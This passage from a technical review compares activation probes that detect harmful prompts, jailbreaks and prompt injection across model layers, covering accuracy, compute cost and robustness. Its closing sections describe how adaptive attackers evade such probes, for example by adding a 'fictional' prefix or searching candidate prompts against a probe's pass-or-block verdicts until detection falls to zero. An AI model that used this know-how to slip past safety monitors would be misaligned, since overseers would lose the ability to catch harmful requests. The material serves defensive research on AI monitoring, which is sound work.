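The score lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the activation's overall size, which varies from layer to layer. HERALD then reduces the curve to seven features and passes them to a neural network with 288 parameters.

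The table shows the features for two invented prompts in a six-layer model. Prompt A has scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45, and prompt B has scores of 0.02, −0.03, 0.05, −0.02, 0.10 and 0.45. The onset layer is the first layer with a score above a threshold, which is 0.2 in this example. HERALD sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores in the training data.

| Feature | Prompt A | Prompt B |
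|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average score | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| Rise from first layer to last | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Curvature (average size of the change in slope) | 0.055 | 0.175 |
| Monotonicity (share of steps that go up) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Onset layer | 4 | 6 |
| Score at the onset layer | 0.25 | 0.45 |

A probe on the last layer's score can't distinguish these prompts. HERALD can, and it would probably rate A as more suspicious because A's score rises early and steadily.

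In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts had scores near zero until about layer 8, rose through the middle layers and ended at roughly 0.4 or more. Harmless prompts stayed flat or moved up and down around zero. The average onset layer varied a lot with the kind of harm:

| Kind of prompt | Onset in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Onset in OLMo2-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 8.7 |
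| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The paper attributes the jailbreak result to these prompts hiding their intent and revealing it gradually. If so, their onset should be late, but it is the earliest in the table. A simpler explanation is that the early layers detect the format of a jailbreak, as they probably did in Mia and colleagues' experiments.

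If each signal persists once it appears, a single probe at layer 22 can detect all seven kinds of harm, even though their signals first appear at different layers. Combining layers helps only if some signals fade before others appear, or if the way the score changes across layers adds information beyond its final value.

HERALD's average F1 over eight benchmarks was 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 89.3 on OLMo2-7B and 84.7 on Qwen3-8B. Depending on the model, this was 2.8 to 4.6 points above the better of the two other activation-based detectors in the main results. One of these reads differences between fixed layers, and the other is a linear classifier that the paper describes in one place as reading the embedding layer and in another as reading the last layer. The main results don't include a well-tuned probe on a middle layer.

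The ablations do include a better baseline, the single layer with the highest F1 on validation data:

| What the classifier reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Middle third of the layers | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers, raw scores | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
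| All layers, seven features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

HERALD's lead shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.3 points when compared with the best single layer. Builders can choose a layer by running a layer sweep on validation data, though the paper calls this baseline an "oracle" that they couldn't have in practice.

Passing the raw scores from all layers to a small network worked no better than using the best single layer, so the gain seems to come from the seven features rather than from access to more layers. This control may have been slightly weak, though, because the paper lists the same 288 parameters for it as for HERALD. With 32 inputs, that allows only about eight hidden units, compared with 32 in HERALD.

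On the seven benchmarks included in both averages, HERALD averages 88.5 on OLMo2-7B and the best single layer averages 87.5, a lead of 1.0 point. A later table in the paper gives the lead as 1.8 points because it mistakenly compares HERALD's average over eight benchmarks with the single layer's average over seven. The largest difference was on WildJailbreak, where HERALD scored 98.4 and the single layer 96.5, so the shape of the curve may be most useful for detecting jailbreaks.

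The paper's comparison with separate safety classifiers also needs correcting. The eight scores listed for Llama Guard 3 average 90.3, not the reported 87.8, and 90.3 is higher than HERALD's average on any of the four models. HERALD beat every safety classifier on WildJailbreak only with OLMo2-7B, not with every model as stated in the paper. HERALD also flagged 3% to 6% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, so at this threshold it would be suitable for the first stage of a cascade but not for refusing requests outright.

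### Sentinel, the USENIX Security framework

SIREN and HERALD read every layer. At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, presented Sentinel, which reads only five to eight. Their method looks for layers that are accurate individually and make different mistakes:

1. Train a small neural network on the last token's activation at every layer, and discard layers with a low AUROC.
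2. Rewrite harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as adding "The following content is fictional" or a role-play instruction, and record each layer's average score for each kind of rewrite.
3. Start with the layer that has the highest AUROC, then go down the ranking and add a layer only if its pattern of scores differs enough from those of the layers already chosen.
4. Concatenate the chosen layers' activations and train one classifier on them.

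Neighbouring layers had very similar score patterns, so the method mostly picked layers some distance apart. It chose layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28 and 32 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

The rewrites gave the best evidence that layers can complement each other. In Qwen3-4B, early layers still detected most harmful prompts with the "fictional" prefix, but the last layers missed most of them. Adding text at the end of the prompt mainly disrupted the middle layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that one layer can detect harmful prompts that another misses. That is plausible, but they measured only how many harmful prompts each layer caught, not how many harmless prompts in the same formats it flagged. A layer that flags anything with an odd prefix would therefore look robust.

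Sentinel's average accuracy over four test sets ranged from 90.5% to 93.7% across six models, but these averages overstate how well it detects harmful text in general. It was trained on 1,000 captions derived from explicit images and 1,000 pleasant descriptions of home life, and three of the test sets contain prompts for generating prohibited images. The fourth, Labelled, is a broader collection of toxic and neutral text, and Sentinel's accuracy there was about 84% with every model. On Qwen3-4B, it caught 99.96% of the harmful texts in Labelled with a precision of 84.5%. About 84.5% of the texts were harmful, so Sentinel must have flagged nearly every text, and a detector that flagged everything would have done just as well.

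The paper doesn't report benchmark scores for a single-layer version of Sentinel. In its two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless prompts overlap at layer 20 and separate when several layers are combined, but such plots can hide a separation that a classifier would find in the full activation. Replacing the chosen layers with another group lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%. This suggests that the choice of layers matters somewhat, but both versions used several layers, so the result doesn't show whether combining layers works better than reading one.

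Selecting layers because they behave differently is also risky. Sentinel selected layer 1 in five of the six models. Layer 1 probably differs from later layers because it responds to wording or topic, like the early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* Adding such a layer can improve results on familiar data while making the detector rely more on a shortcut.

### The case for a single layer

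Each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so neighbouring layers contain mostly the same information and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging scores removes only the errors that the layers don't share. If K layers are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging increases the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of

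√(K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ))

Suppose one layer separates the two classes by 4 standard deviations and the scores follow a normal distribution. The formula then gives these results:

| Layers averaged | Correlation of errors | Separation | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.00 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.14 | 85% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 4.21 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.90 | 96% |

When errors are highly correlated, combining 32 layers is barely better than combining three. Three layers with less correlated errors do much better than either, so a builder who wants to combine layers should start with a few that are far apart. But the calculation assumes that the layers are equally accurate, and distant layers often aren't. Averaging a good middle layer with a poor early one can easily make the detector worse.

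Concatenating layers increases the risk of overfitting. With 200 training prompts and 4,096 input features from one layer, a linear probe can already fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Using all 32 layers raises the number of features to 131,072 and gives the probe many more chance patterns to fit. Stronger penalties on the weights help, and so does reducing each layer to one score before combining the scores, as in HERALD.

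*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested this kind of concatenation. Its probes detect whether an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. Across four positions in the model, linear probes on a single layer had a mean AUROC of 0.964 (range 0.948 to 0.972), and linear probes on three adjacent layers had a mean of 0.956 (range 0.921 to 0.971). Small neural networks did worse than linear probes, whether they read one layer or three.

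Adjacent layers are the least promising to combine, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from layers further apart. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) provides broader evidence from a detector that reads one, two, three, five or eight layers, with the same classifier design and training method each time. However many layers it read, its AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 0.958 for harmful prompts and between 0.965 and 0.968 for harmful answers.

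The same detector also looks for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and extra layers did help with this task. AUROC rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight. The single layer was the model's last, so a well-chosen middle layer might have achieved some of that gain alone. SingProbe uses three layers because adding more increased the detector's size, memory use and delay for very little benefit.

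Combining layers also makes a detector harder to maintain. The software that runs the model must copy out the activations of every layer the detector reads, and a builder who updates the model has to check that the detector still works with all of them. The detector also can't produce a score until the deepest of its layers has run. Each of these drawbacks may be small, but they are hard to justify for a gain of a few thousandths of AUROC.

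### Separating the effect of depth from classifier size

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish a probe's capacity (its number of parameters) from its input span (the layers and tokens it reads). Their most complex design is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers. They found that probes with greater capacity were better at detecting sabotage by AI agents. All four of their designs read the same six layers, so the number of layers can't explain the differences between them. The larger designs also read many tokens while the simpler ones read only one, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of capacity.

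To separate depth from capacity, a builder needs at least four detectors: a linear probe and a small neural network, each trained on one layer and on several. Here are invented results for recall at a 0.1% false positive rate:

| Classifier | Layer 20 | Layers 12, 20 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 90% | 91% |

The score rises 5 points from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell, with 4 points coming from the network and 1 from the extra layers. Comparing only those two cells would suggest that combining layers adds all 5 points, and published comparisons like SIREN's report only those two.

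Even this design leaves some explanations open, because reading three layers also triples the number of inputs, and averaging several probes can reduce noise even if they all read the same layer. Three further comparisons help:

- Compress the three layers' activations to the width of one, for example with principal component analysis, before training the classifier. If the gain disappears, it may have come from the larger number of inputs, though compression can also discard useful information.
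- Average three probes trained at the same layer on different samples of the training data. If they do as well as three probes at different layers, the gain comes from averaging and not from depth.
- Compare three neighbouring layers with three widely spaced ones. If different depths really contain different information about harm, the spaced layers should do better.

The single-layer baseline also has to be strong. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of their model by cross-validated AUROC on the training data, keeping paired examples in the same fold, and chose the earliest layer with the highest score. A multi-layer detector should have to beat a layer chosen this carefully, with the same training data and amount of tuning, because beating the last layer or an arbitrary middle one is weak evidence that combining layers helps.

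For methods that combine scores, the builder should train the combining step on prompts that weren't used to train the probes. A probe's scores on its own training prompts are unrealistically accurate, especially when there are few prompts, so the combining step will give too much weight to the layers whose probes overfit most. Cross-validation solves this, because each prompt gets its scores from probes trained on the other folds.

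The sensible order is to find the best single layer, try a slightly larger classifier on it, and then add one distant layer that also passes the checks for wording and topic. Comparing the one-layer and two-layer detectors on the same harmful prompts, at the same false positive rate, will show whether the second layer catches enough extra cases to be worth keeping.

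## What depth costs in compute and delay

The amount of computation a deeper probe adds depends on why the model is running. If the model is going to answer the prompt anyway, probing a late layer takes no more computation than probing an early one, and the only difference is that the score is ready later. If a separate model runs just to supply the detector with activations, every layer up to the one the probe reads adds computation.

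### A probe on a model that runs anyway

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe on every layer needs

operations per token = 2 × layers × width

where width is how many numbers one activation has. A language model uses each of its N parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a separate classifier takes about 2N operations. (This ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the prompt.)

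In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues apply both formulas to Google's open Gemma 3 models. They describe the 27-billion-parameter model as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096, so an all-layer probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

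*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), Google's guide to the model, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the earlier dimensions are wrong. The 4,096 in that listing is the size of an intermediate step in attention. The correct count is 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations, which is still 12,000 times fewer than the separate classifier needs.

According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the newer Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers of the same width. A probe on any one layer takes 10,752 operations per token. Probing all 60 takes 645,120, about 0.001% of the 61 billion that the model itself uses. Compute is therefore no reason to prefer an early layer here or to avoid reading several.

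Probes have a smaller advantage in measured time, but the ranking is the same. On a consumer graphics card, Llorente-Saguer timed separate safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 50 to 90 milliseconds (ms) per prompt. A probe took 26 ms when the model ran only to supply its activations, and 4 ms when it used activations from a pass the model was already making. The probe's arithmetic should take microseconds, so most of those 4 ms are probably software overhead.

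Sharing a model also saves memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) attached probes to Llama-3.2-3B and reported that the whole system used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes. Running a separate safety classifier before the model raised that to between 8.0 and 22.8 gigabytes, depending on the classifier's size.

### Getting activations out of the model

Operation counts leave out the cost of moving data, which can be much larger than the cost of the probe. At two bytes per number, the activations for one prompt take up

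bytes = 2 × tokens × layers × width

Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* gives an example for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. For a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, four layers of Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096, produce 268 megabytes of hidden states, and all 36 layers would produce 2.4 gigabytes. A last-token probe on one layer needs only 8 kilobytes.

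How the software copies the data matters as much as the amount. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) copied every layer's activations from the graphics processor (GPU) to main memory while vLLM served requests. With the vLLM Hook plugin, the model paused during each copy, and even at one request per second the median time to the first token rose from 12–34 ms to 152–252 ms. Their system, DMI-Lib, copies in the background and slowed serving by about 6% on average under moderate load.

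The link between the GPU and main memory limits how much data can be copied in the background. When Yu and colleagues captured values at 325 points in a model, including its attention patterns, processing prompts took about seven to eight times as long.

*vLLM Hook* reports that its plugin is fast when it copies only the last token's activation, and that the delay then doesn't grow with prompt length. This is plausible because so little data is copied, and it doesn't contradict the slow result for copying everything. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* found that vLLM's built-in extraction feature slowed prompt processing by 20% to 42%, while DMI slowed it by 2% to 14%. ProjectDMX develops DMI, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Schmitt-Ulms also acknowledges that the first version of vLLM's feature makes the model wait during writes to disk.

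A deployed detector can avoid nearly all of this by computing its score on the GPU as soon as the layer has run, and exporting only the score. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) takes this approach with detectors that are small logical rules, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. The software computes only the features a rule needs, records which ones have fired and discards the rest. With 1,000 of these detectors reading several layers at once, vLLM kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput.

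A layer sweep still has to store activations, which take up a lot of space when prompts are long. For 10,000 prompts of 8,000 tokens, activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B would fill about 2.7 terabytes. If the probe averages activations over tokens, the builder can save only the averages. Otherwise, it makes sense to sweep on shorter prompts and run a final check on long ones.

Large models run on several chips. Some systems put the early layers on one chip and the late layers on another, so the inputs to a multi-layer probe are on different chips. A linear probe's score is a sum, so each chip can compute its own part, such as w₁₂·h₁₂ or w₂₈·h₂₈, and pass on a single number per token. This also works if the system splits each activation across chips. With a neural network on the joined activations, the chips have to exchange more, at least one number per token for each unit in the network's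 first layer.

vLLM's built-in feature for reading activations works on a single machine when each layer is split across chips or when each chip holds a full copy of the model. *vLLM-Lens* reports that its research plugin also handles models split by layer.

### Stopping a flagged prompt midway

A probe at an early layer can raise a flag before the rest of the model has run. Suppose a model has 64 layers and takes 400 ms to process a prompt, with the time spread evenly over the layers. If the system stops a flagged prompt immediately, and it stops one prompt in a thousand, the savings are:

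| Layer the probe reads | Score ready after | Time saved on a stopped prompt | Average saving over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 ms | 350 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 16 | 100 ms | 300 ms | 0.30 ms |
| 32 | 200 ms | 200 ms | 0.20 ms |
| 48 | 300 ms | 100 ms | 0.10 ms |
| 64 | 400 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Moving the probe from layer 48 to layer 16 saves an average of 0.2 ms per prompt, or 0.05% of the processing time, which doesn't justify even a small loss of recall. Most of the benefit of blocking a prompt comes from not generating the answer, which could take several seconds. A probe at any layer in the table can block the prompt before generation begins.

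Even this small saving is hard to achieve. Serving systems process many prompts together, and they get much of their speed by replaying a fixed sequence of GPU operations without returning to the CPU between steps. Stopping one prompt between layers would interrupt that sequence for all of them. It is simpler to let the pass finish and check the flag before sending the first token.

Detectors can save more compute on long prompts, because many systems process them in chunks. If a prompt has four equal chunks and the harmful request is in the first, the system can stop after that chunk and avoid three-quarters of the work, whichever layer the probe reads. This requires a pooling rule that gives a score before the prompt ends, so a probe that reads only the last token won't work.

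An early layer is more useful in a cascade, where it gives the second detector a head start. Harmless prompts also benefit, since most of the prompts that a first stage sends onward are harmless. If the second detector takes t milliseconds on its own hardware and the main model takes T milliseconds to process the prompt, the second detector finishes in time as long as the probe's layer k satisfies

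k ≤ L × (1 − t/T)

where L is the number of layers. With a 90 ms second detector and the model above, any layer up to 49 adds no delay. A probe at layer 60 leaves only 25 ms, so the user waits another 65 ms. This is a reason to avoid the last few layers, but it doesn't favour layer 10 over layer 40.

For builders who still want a very early score, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training. It compares the signs of the numbers in the last token's activation with a pattern built from a few words about weapons and violence. In eight small models, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers.

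The harder test used harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a runaway process. By 19% depth, AUROC was 0.86 to 0.95 in seven of the eight models and 0.79 in the other. That might be good enough for the first stage of a cascade, but a detector with an AUROC in this range is unlikely to have useful recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### A separate model cut off at one layer

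Some builders can't read the main model's activations, for example because they use it through another company's service. They can instead use a smaller open model as the detector, training a probe on one of its middle layers and deleting the layers above. Compute falls roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, so keeping 12 of 32 layers takes about 38% of the smaller model's full compute.

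In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier at each layer of six models and measured F1, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. The table shows how well the classifiers separated safe from unsafe prompts for three of the models.

| Model | Layers kept | Parameters kept | F1 after cutting | F1 with all layers |
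|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 of 24 (21%) | 43% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 (44%) | 56% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 of 32 (28%) | 33% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 (38%) | 42% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Memory falls by less than compute because the model keeps its table of word vectors, which takes up a large share of a small model's memory but requires almost no computation.

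The accuracy figures probably overstate how well early layers work. All the unsafe prompts came from SALAD and all the safe ones from a collection of real chatbot conversations, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. In a separate test on prompt injection, a classifier on the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an F1 of 0.96, against 0.98 for the best layer, so the wording of the prompts in that dataset must contain strong clues to the label.

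*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) offers more careful evidence on a harder task. Jiao and Anderson, both members of the SIREN team, built TACIT, which judges whether an AI agent did something unsafe over a whole sequence of messages and actions. It reads the activations of a separate Qwen3-4B model, not the agent's. A linear probe did best at layer 22 of 36, with a macro F1 of 80.9 on validation data, compared with 79.0 at the last layer.

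Jiao and Anderson calculated that dropping the 14 layers above layer 22 should save about 39% of the model's computation, but they did not measure the saving. In their tests, the multi-layer version of their detector scored 85.3 for accuracy without those layers and 86.2 with them. Both scores come from the six benchmarks that also supplied the training data. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the full version scored only 65.7, so a shortened detector needs its own test on unfamiliar data.

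TACIT took 40 ms to answer, compared with 53 ms for AgentDoG and 215 ms for Qwen3Guard, two safety models of the same size. It was faster because it needs only one pass through the model, not because of depth. The other two generate their verdicts as text, which takes another pass for each token. If time falls in proportion to the number of layers, cutting the model after layer 22 would reduce TACIT's time to about 24 ms.

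A detector can stop early only when it is confident, rather than at the same layer for every prompt. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this on a 28-layer classifier for general decisions, not for safety. At each exit point, the classifier stops if its most likely answer is probable enough, and otherwise continues from the same activations. With exits at every layer from 14 to 27, it ran 22.8 layers on average and changed 0.7% of decisions on familiar data. Deleting six layers left 22 and changed 0.9%, so stopping early gained almost nothing over this simpler method.

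A single exit at layer 20, with its confidence recalibrated, did better on familiar data, running 20.4 layers on average and changing 0.8% of decisions. On public datasets it ran 26.3 of the 28 layers, because the classifier was rarely confident enough to stop. Early exits may therefore stop saving compute when the traffic changes. A harm detector must also exit early on harmless prompts, since doing so only on harmful ones would save very little.

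### Anthropic's study of reusing the main model

A detector can also reuse the main model's computation for most of its processing, then add a layer of its own. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with three kinds of probe. Anthropic's existing defence relied on separate classifiers, and using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

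The detectors read only the prompt and looked for attempts to get information about biological weapons. They were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 jailbreaks that had worked on a Claude model. Performance was measured by log-space AUROC.

The three probes differ in how they handle tokens:

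- The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens and scores the result.
- The EMA (exponential moving average) probe has the same weights, but scores each token separately. It keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports the highest value that the average reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the last token.

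The running average helps with long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens that all score 0.1, except for three in a row that score 0.9. The plain average is 0.102, so the harmful passage barely raises it. The running average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8 over those three tokens.

The fourth detector has its own retrained copy of the model's last layer. The main model runs as usual up to that layer, and the copy then completes the suffix with "harmful" or "not". Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared all four detectors with separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the main model.

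| Detector | Added compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The added compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the model's architecture. The 4.25% would fit 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for one extra layer in an 80-layer model. The 3% depends on prompt length. The suffix has a little under 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens, which adds about 3% to the compute for a 4,300-token prompt but more than doubles it for a 100-token prompt.

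Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. Retraining fewer layers saves compute, because a detector that branches off from the main model has to run its own version of every layer after the branch. In an 80-layer model, branching before the last 16 layers would add about 20% to the compute, while branching before the last layer would add only 1.25%. The opposite holds for a separate model that stops at the probe's layer, which uses more compute the later that layer is.

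The team also used each detector as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully retrained copy of the main model as the second stage. The cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. Harmful prompts are too rare in real traffic to affect the total. Since the second stage costs as much as the main model, sending on 5% of prompts after an EMA probe costs 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%.

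With the EMA probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the second stage on every prompt, with no significant loss of performance. Below 5% of that compute, the EMA probe was the better first stage because it leaves more for the second. At 5%, the formula shows that the EMA probe can send on 4.9% of prompts, while the retrained layer can send on only 0.75% because it uses most of the compute itself. Anthropic's later cascade, which also starts with a probe, used about 40 times less compute than Cunningham and colleagues' single exchange classifier.

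The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. The people who wrote the jailbreaks were attacking other classifiers, on Claude 3.5 models, and knew nothing about the probes, which read activations from a Claude 3 model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that probes could be less robust under direct attack. A cascade has an extra weak point, because a prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The compute comparison is still useful, but the performance column covers only attacks aimed at other classifiers.

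### Prompted probing

Adding a question before reading the activations can improve accuracy, but it takes extra computation. Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied this method, which they call prompted probing, at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They put a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a linear probe on the last token's activation in a version of GPT-4o. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that position.

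The tests covered harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. They also tended to work better on other languages when trained only on English. The best layer was about 75% of the way through the model, with or without the question.

Putting the question only after the text takes much less compute than putting it both before and after, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result for every question. With the question in both places, the model has to process the whole text again for each kind of harm. For a 1,000-token conversation, ten kinds of harm and 30-token questions, putting the question only at the end requires 1,000 + 10 × 30 = 1,300 extra tokens instead of more than 10,000. Accuracy was almost as good with this placement.

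Anthropic's suffix takes even less compute. Tillman and Mossing first rewrote each conversation as plain text inside a new message, so the model couldn't reuse the activations it had computed for the original conversation. Anthropic added its suffix directly to the original prompt, so the model only had to process the extra tokens.

The model only has to process the extra tokens up to the probe's layer, so a shallower probe requires less compute. At 75% depth, the 1,300 tokens take about as much compute as running 975 tokens through the whole model. Moving the probe to 50% depth would reduce that to the equivalent of 650, which could justify a small loss of accuracy if the conversations are long.

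Even then, a prompted probe may not be the best use of compute. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They describe this as anecdotal, but a builder with plenty of labelled data should include such a model in the comparison. Prompted probing is most attractive when labelled examples are scarce, or when the list of harms changes too often to retrain a classifier each time.

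## How probes at different depths hold up under attack

Most published comparisons of layers use prompts whose writers weren't trying to evade a probe. Probes perform much worse when an attacker tries to evade them. In the most direct comparison of two depths, a middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts and an early-layer probe blocked 21%, but neither blocked any of the 300 prompts that an attacker had adapted to it. Probes also failed seriously in several other tests, none of which identified a depth that is safe against an attacker who knows the detector.

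### What the attacker knows

The easiest test for a detector is a fixed collection of old jailbreaks written to attack other models or defences. Near-perfect detection rates on such a test, like those of Mia and colleagues, are weak evidence of robustness because the probe may only be recognising the jailbreaks' formats. Failures are more informative. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that one widely published jailbreak cut their probe's detection rate on RWKV-6, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 100% to 0%, although nobody had tuned the jailbreak against the probe.

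Users of a deployed service often see only whether it blocked an input. They can still learn by trial and error, so the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested defences against persistent human attackers. Its public challenge collected 208,000 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model processes. Fewer than 1% succeeded from start to finish, though that could still mean up to about 2,000 successes. In a second round with stronger defences, no submission beat the full set of defences on the levels that used GPT-4o-mini. These results are for several defences together, so they don't show how well an activation probe would have done alone.

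An attacker with a copy of the detector can try prompts on it before sending any. In some tests the attacker sees only the copy's verdicts, while in others they also see its scores or weights. Access to a copy is realistic if the model and probe are both public. For a private service it is closer to a worst case, but still useful to test because details of a defence can leak.

### Arguments for early, middle and late layers

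The argument for monitoring early layers is that their activations stay close to the words of the prompt, before later layers can make a harmful request look acceptable. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) supports this. At layer 6, the activations of successful jailbreaks were close to those of plain harmful prompts, but they moved towards those of harmless prompts in deeper layers. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found nearly the opposite. Probes in roughly the first 10 layers classified most jailbreaks as safe, while probes in later layers still classified them as harmful.

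Probes on early layers are also vulnerable because the activations there depend heavily on wording, which the attacker chooses. Middle-layer probes should be harder to evade because different wordings of a request produce similar activations once the model has processed their meaning. An attacker who changes the meaning too much won't get a useful answer.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) reports that jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts had similar activations in the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. In layers 0 to 10, activations were similar for all the prompts, including the harmless ones, though this comparison measured only overall similarity.

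Late layers are close to the model's decision whether to comply, which a jailbreak has to change. How well a late probe holds up therefore depends on what it has learned to detect. If it detects refusal, a successful jailbreak removes its signal, but if it detects that the model is about to comply with a harmful request, the attacker can't easily remove the signal without also losing the harmful answer.

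The depth at which attacks take effect also seems to vary between models. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested modified Llama models that can answer from an intermediate layer. When the Llama-3-8B version answered from exit 15, attacks succeeded on only 4% of requests in one test set and 2% in another, but they succeeded far more often at full depth. In the Llama-2-7B version, the success rate rose only gently with depth. The Llama-3 result could be partly because a shortened model is worse at giving harmful answers. Even so, the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that attacks compromise the late layers in every model.

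None of these four studies had an attacker trying to fool a probe, so they can't settle which depth is most robust.

### The layered-safeguards study

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven defences around each of two chat models and attacked the defences separately and in combination. Two of the defences were linear probes, one at layer 16 of 32 (50%) and one at layer 8 (25%). Another was a guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads the text. The researchers set each probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions.

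The experiments used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The main model was Vicuna-7B, chosen because it is easy to jailbreak. If attacks rarely succeeded, the experiments couldn't show whether a defence helps.

The attacker knew which defence it faced and started from prompts that already worked on the undefended model. It tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. It could check each candidate against the probe but used only the verdict (pass or block), not the score. It also used the model's output probabilities, which most outside attackers can't see. Three runs of the attack produced 300 final prompts for each defence.

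| Result on Vicuna-7B | Layer 16 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| One ready-made attack, reused without changes, blocked | 22% | 0% |
| Prompts adapted to the probe, blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success with the probe in place (74% with no defence) | 73% | 75% |

The layer-16 probe looks good on the first two measures, but it gave no measurable protection. The highest score among the 300 adapted prompts was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

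The layer-8 probe had low accuracy even before it was attacked, since it seems to respond mostly to topic or wording. Its failure under attack therefore doesn't show that probes on early layers are easier to fool.
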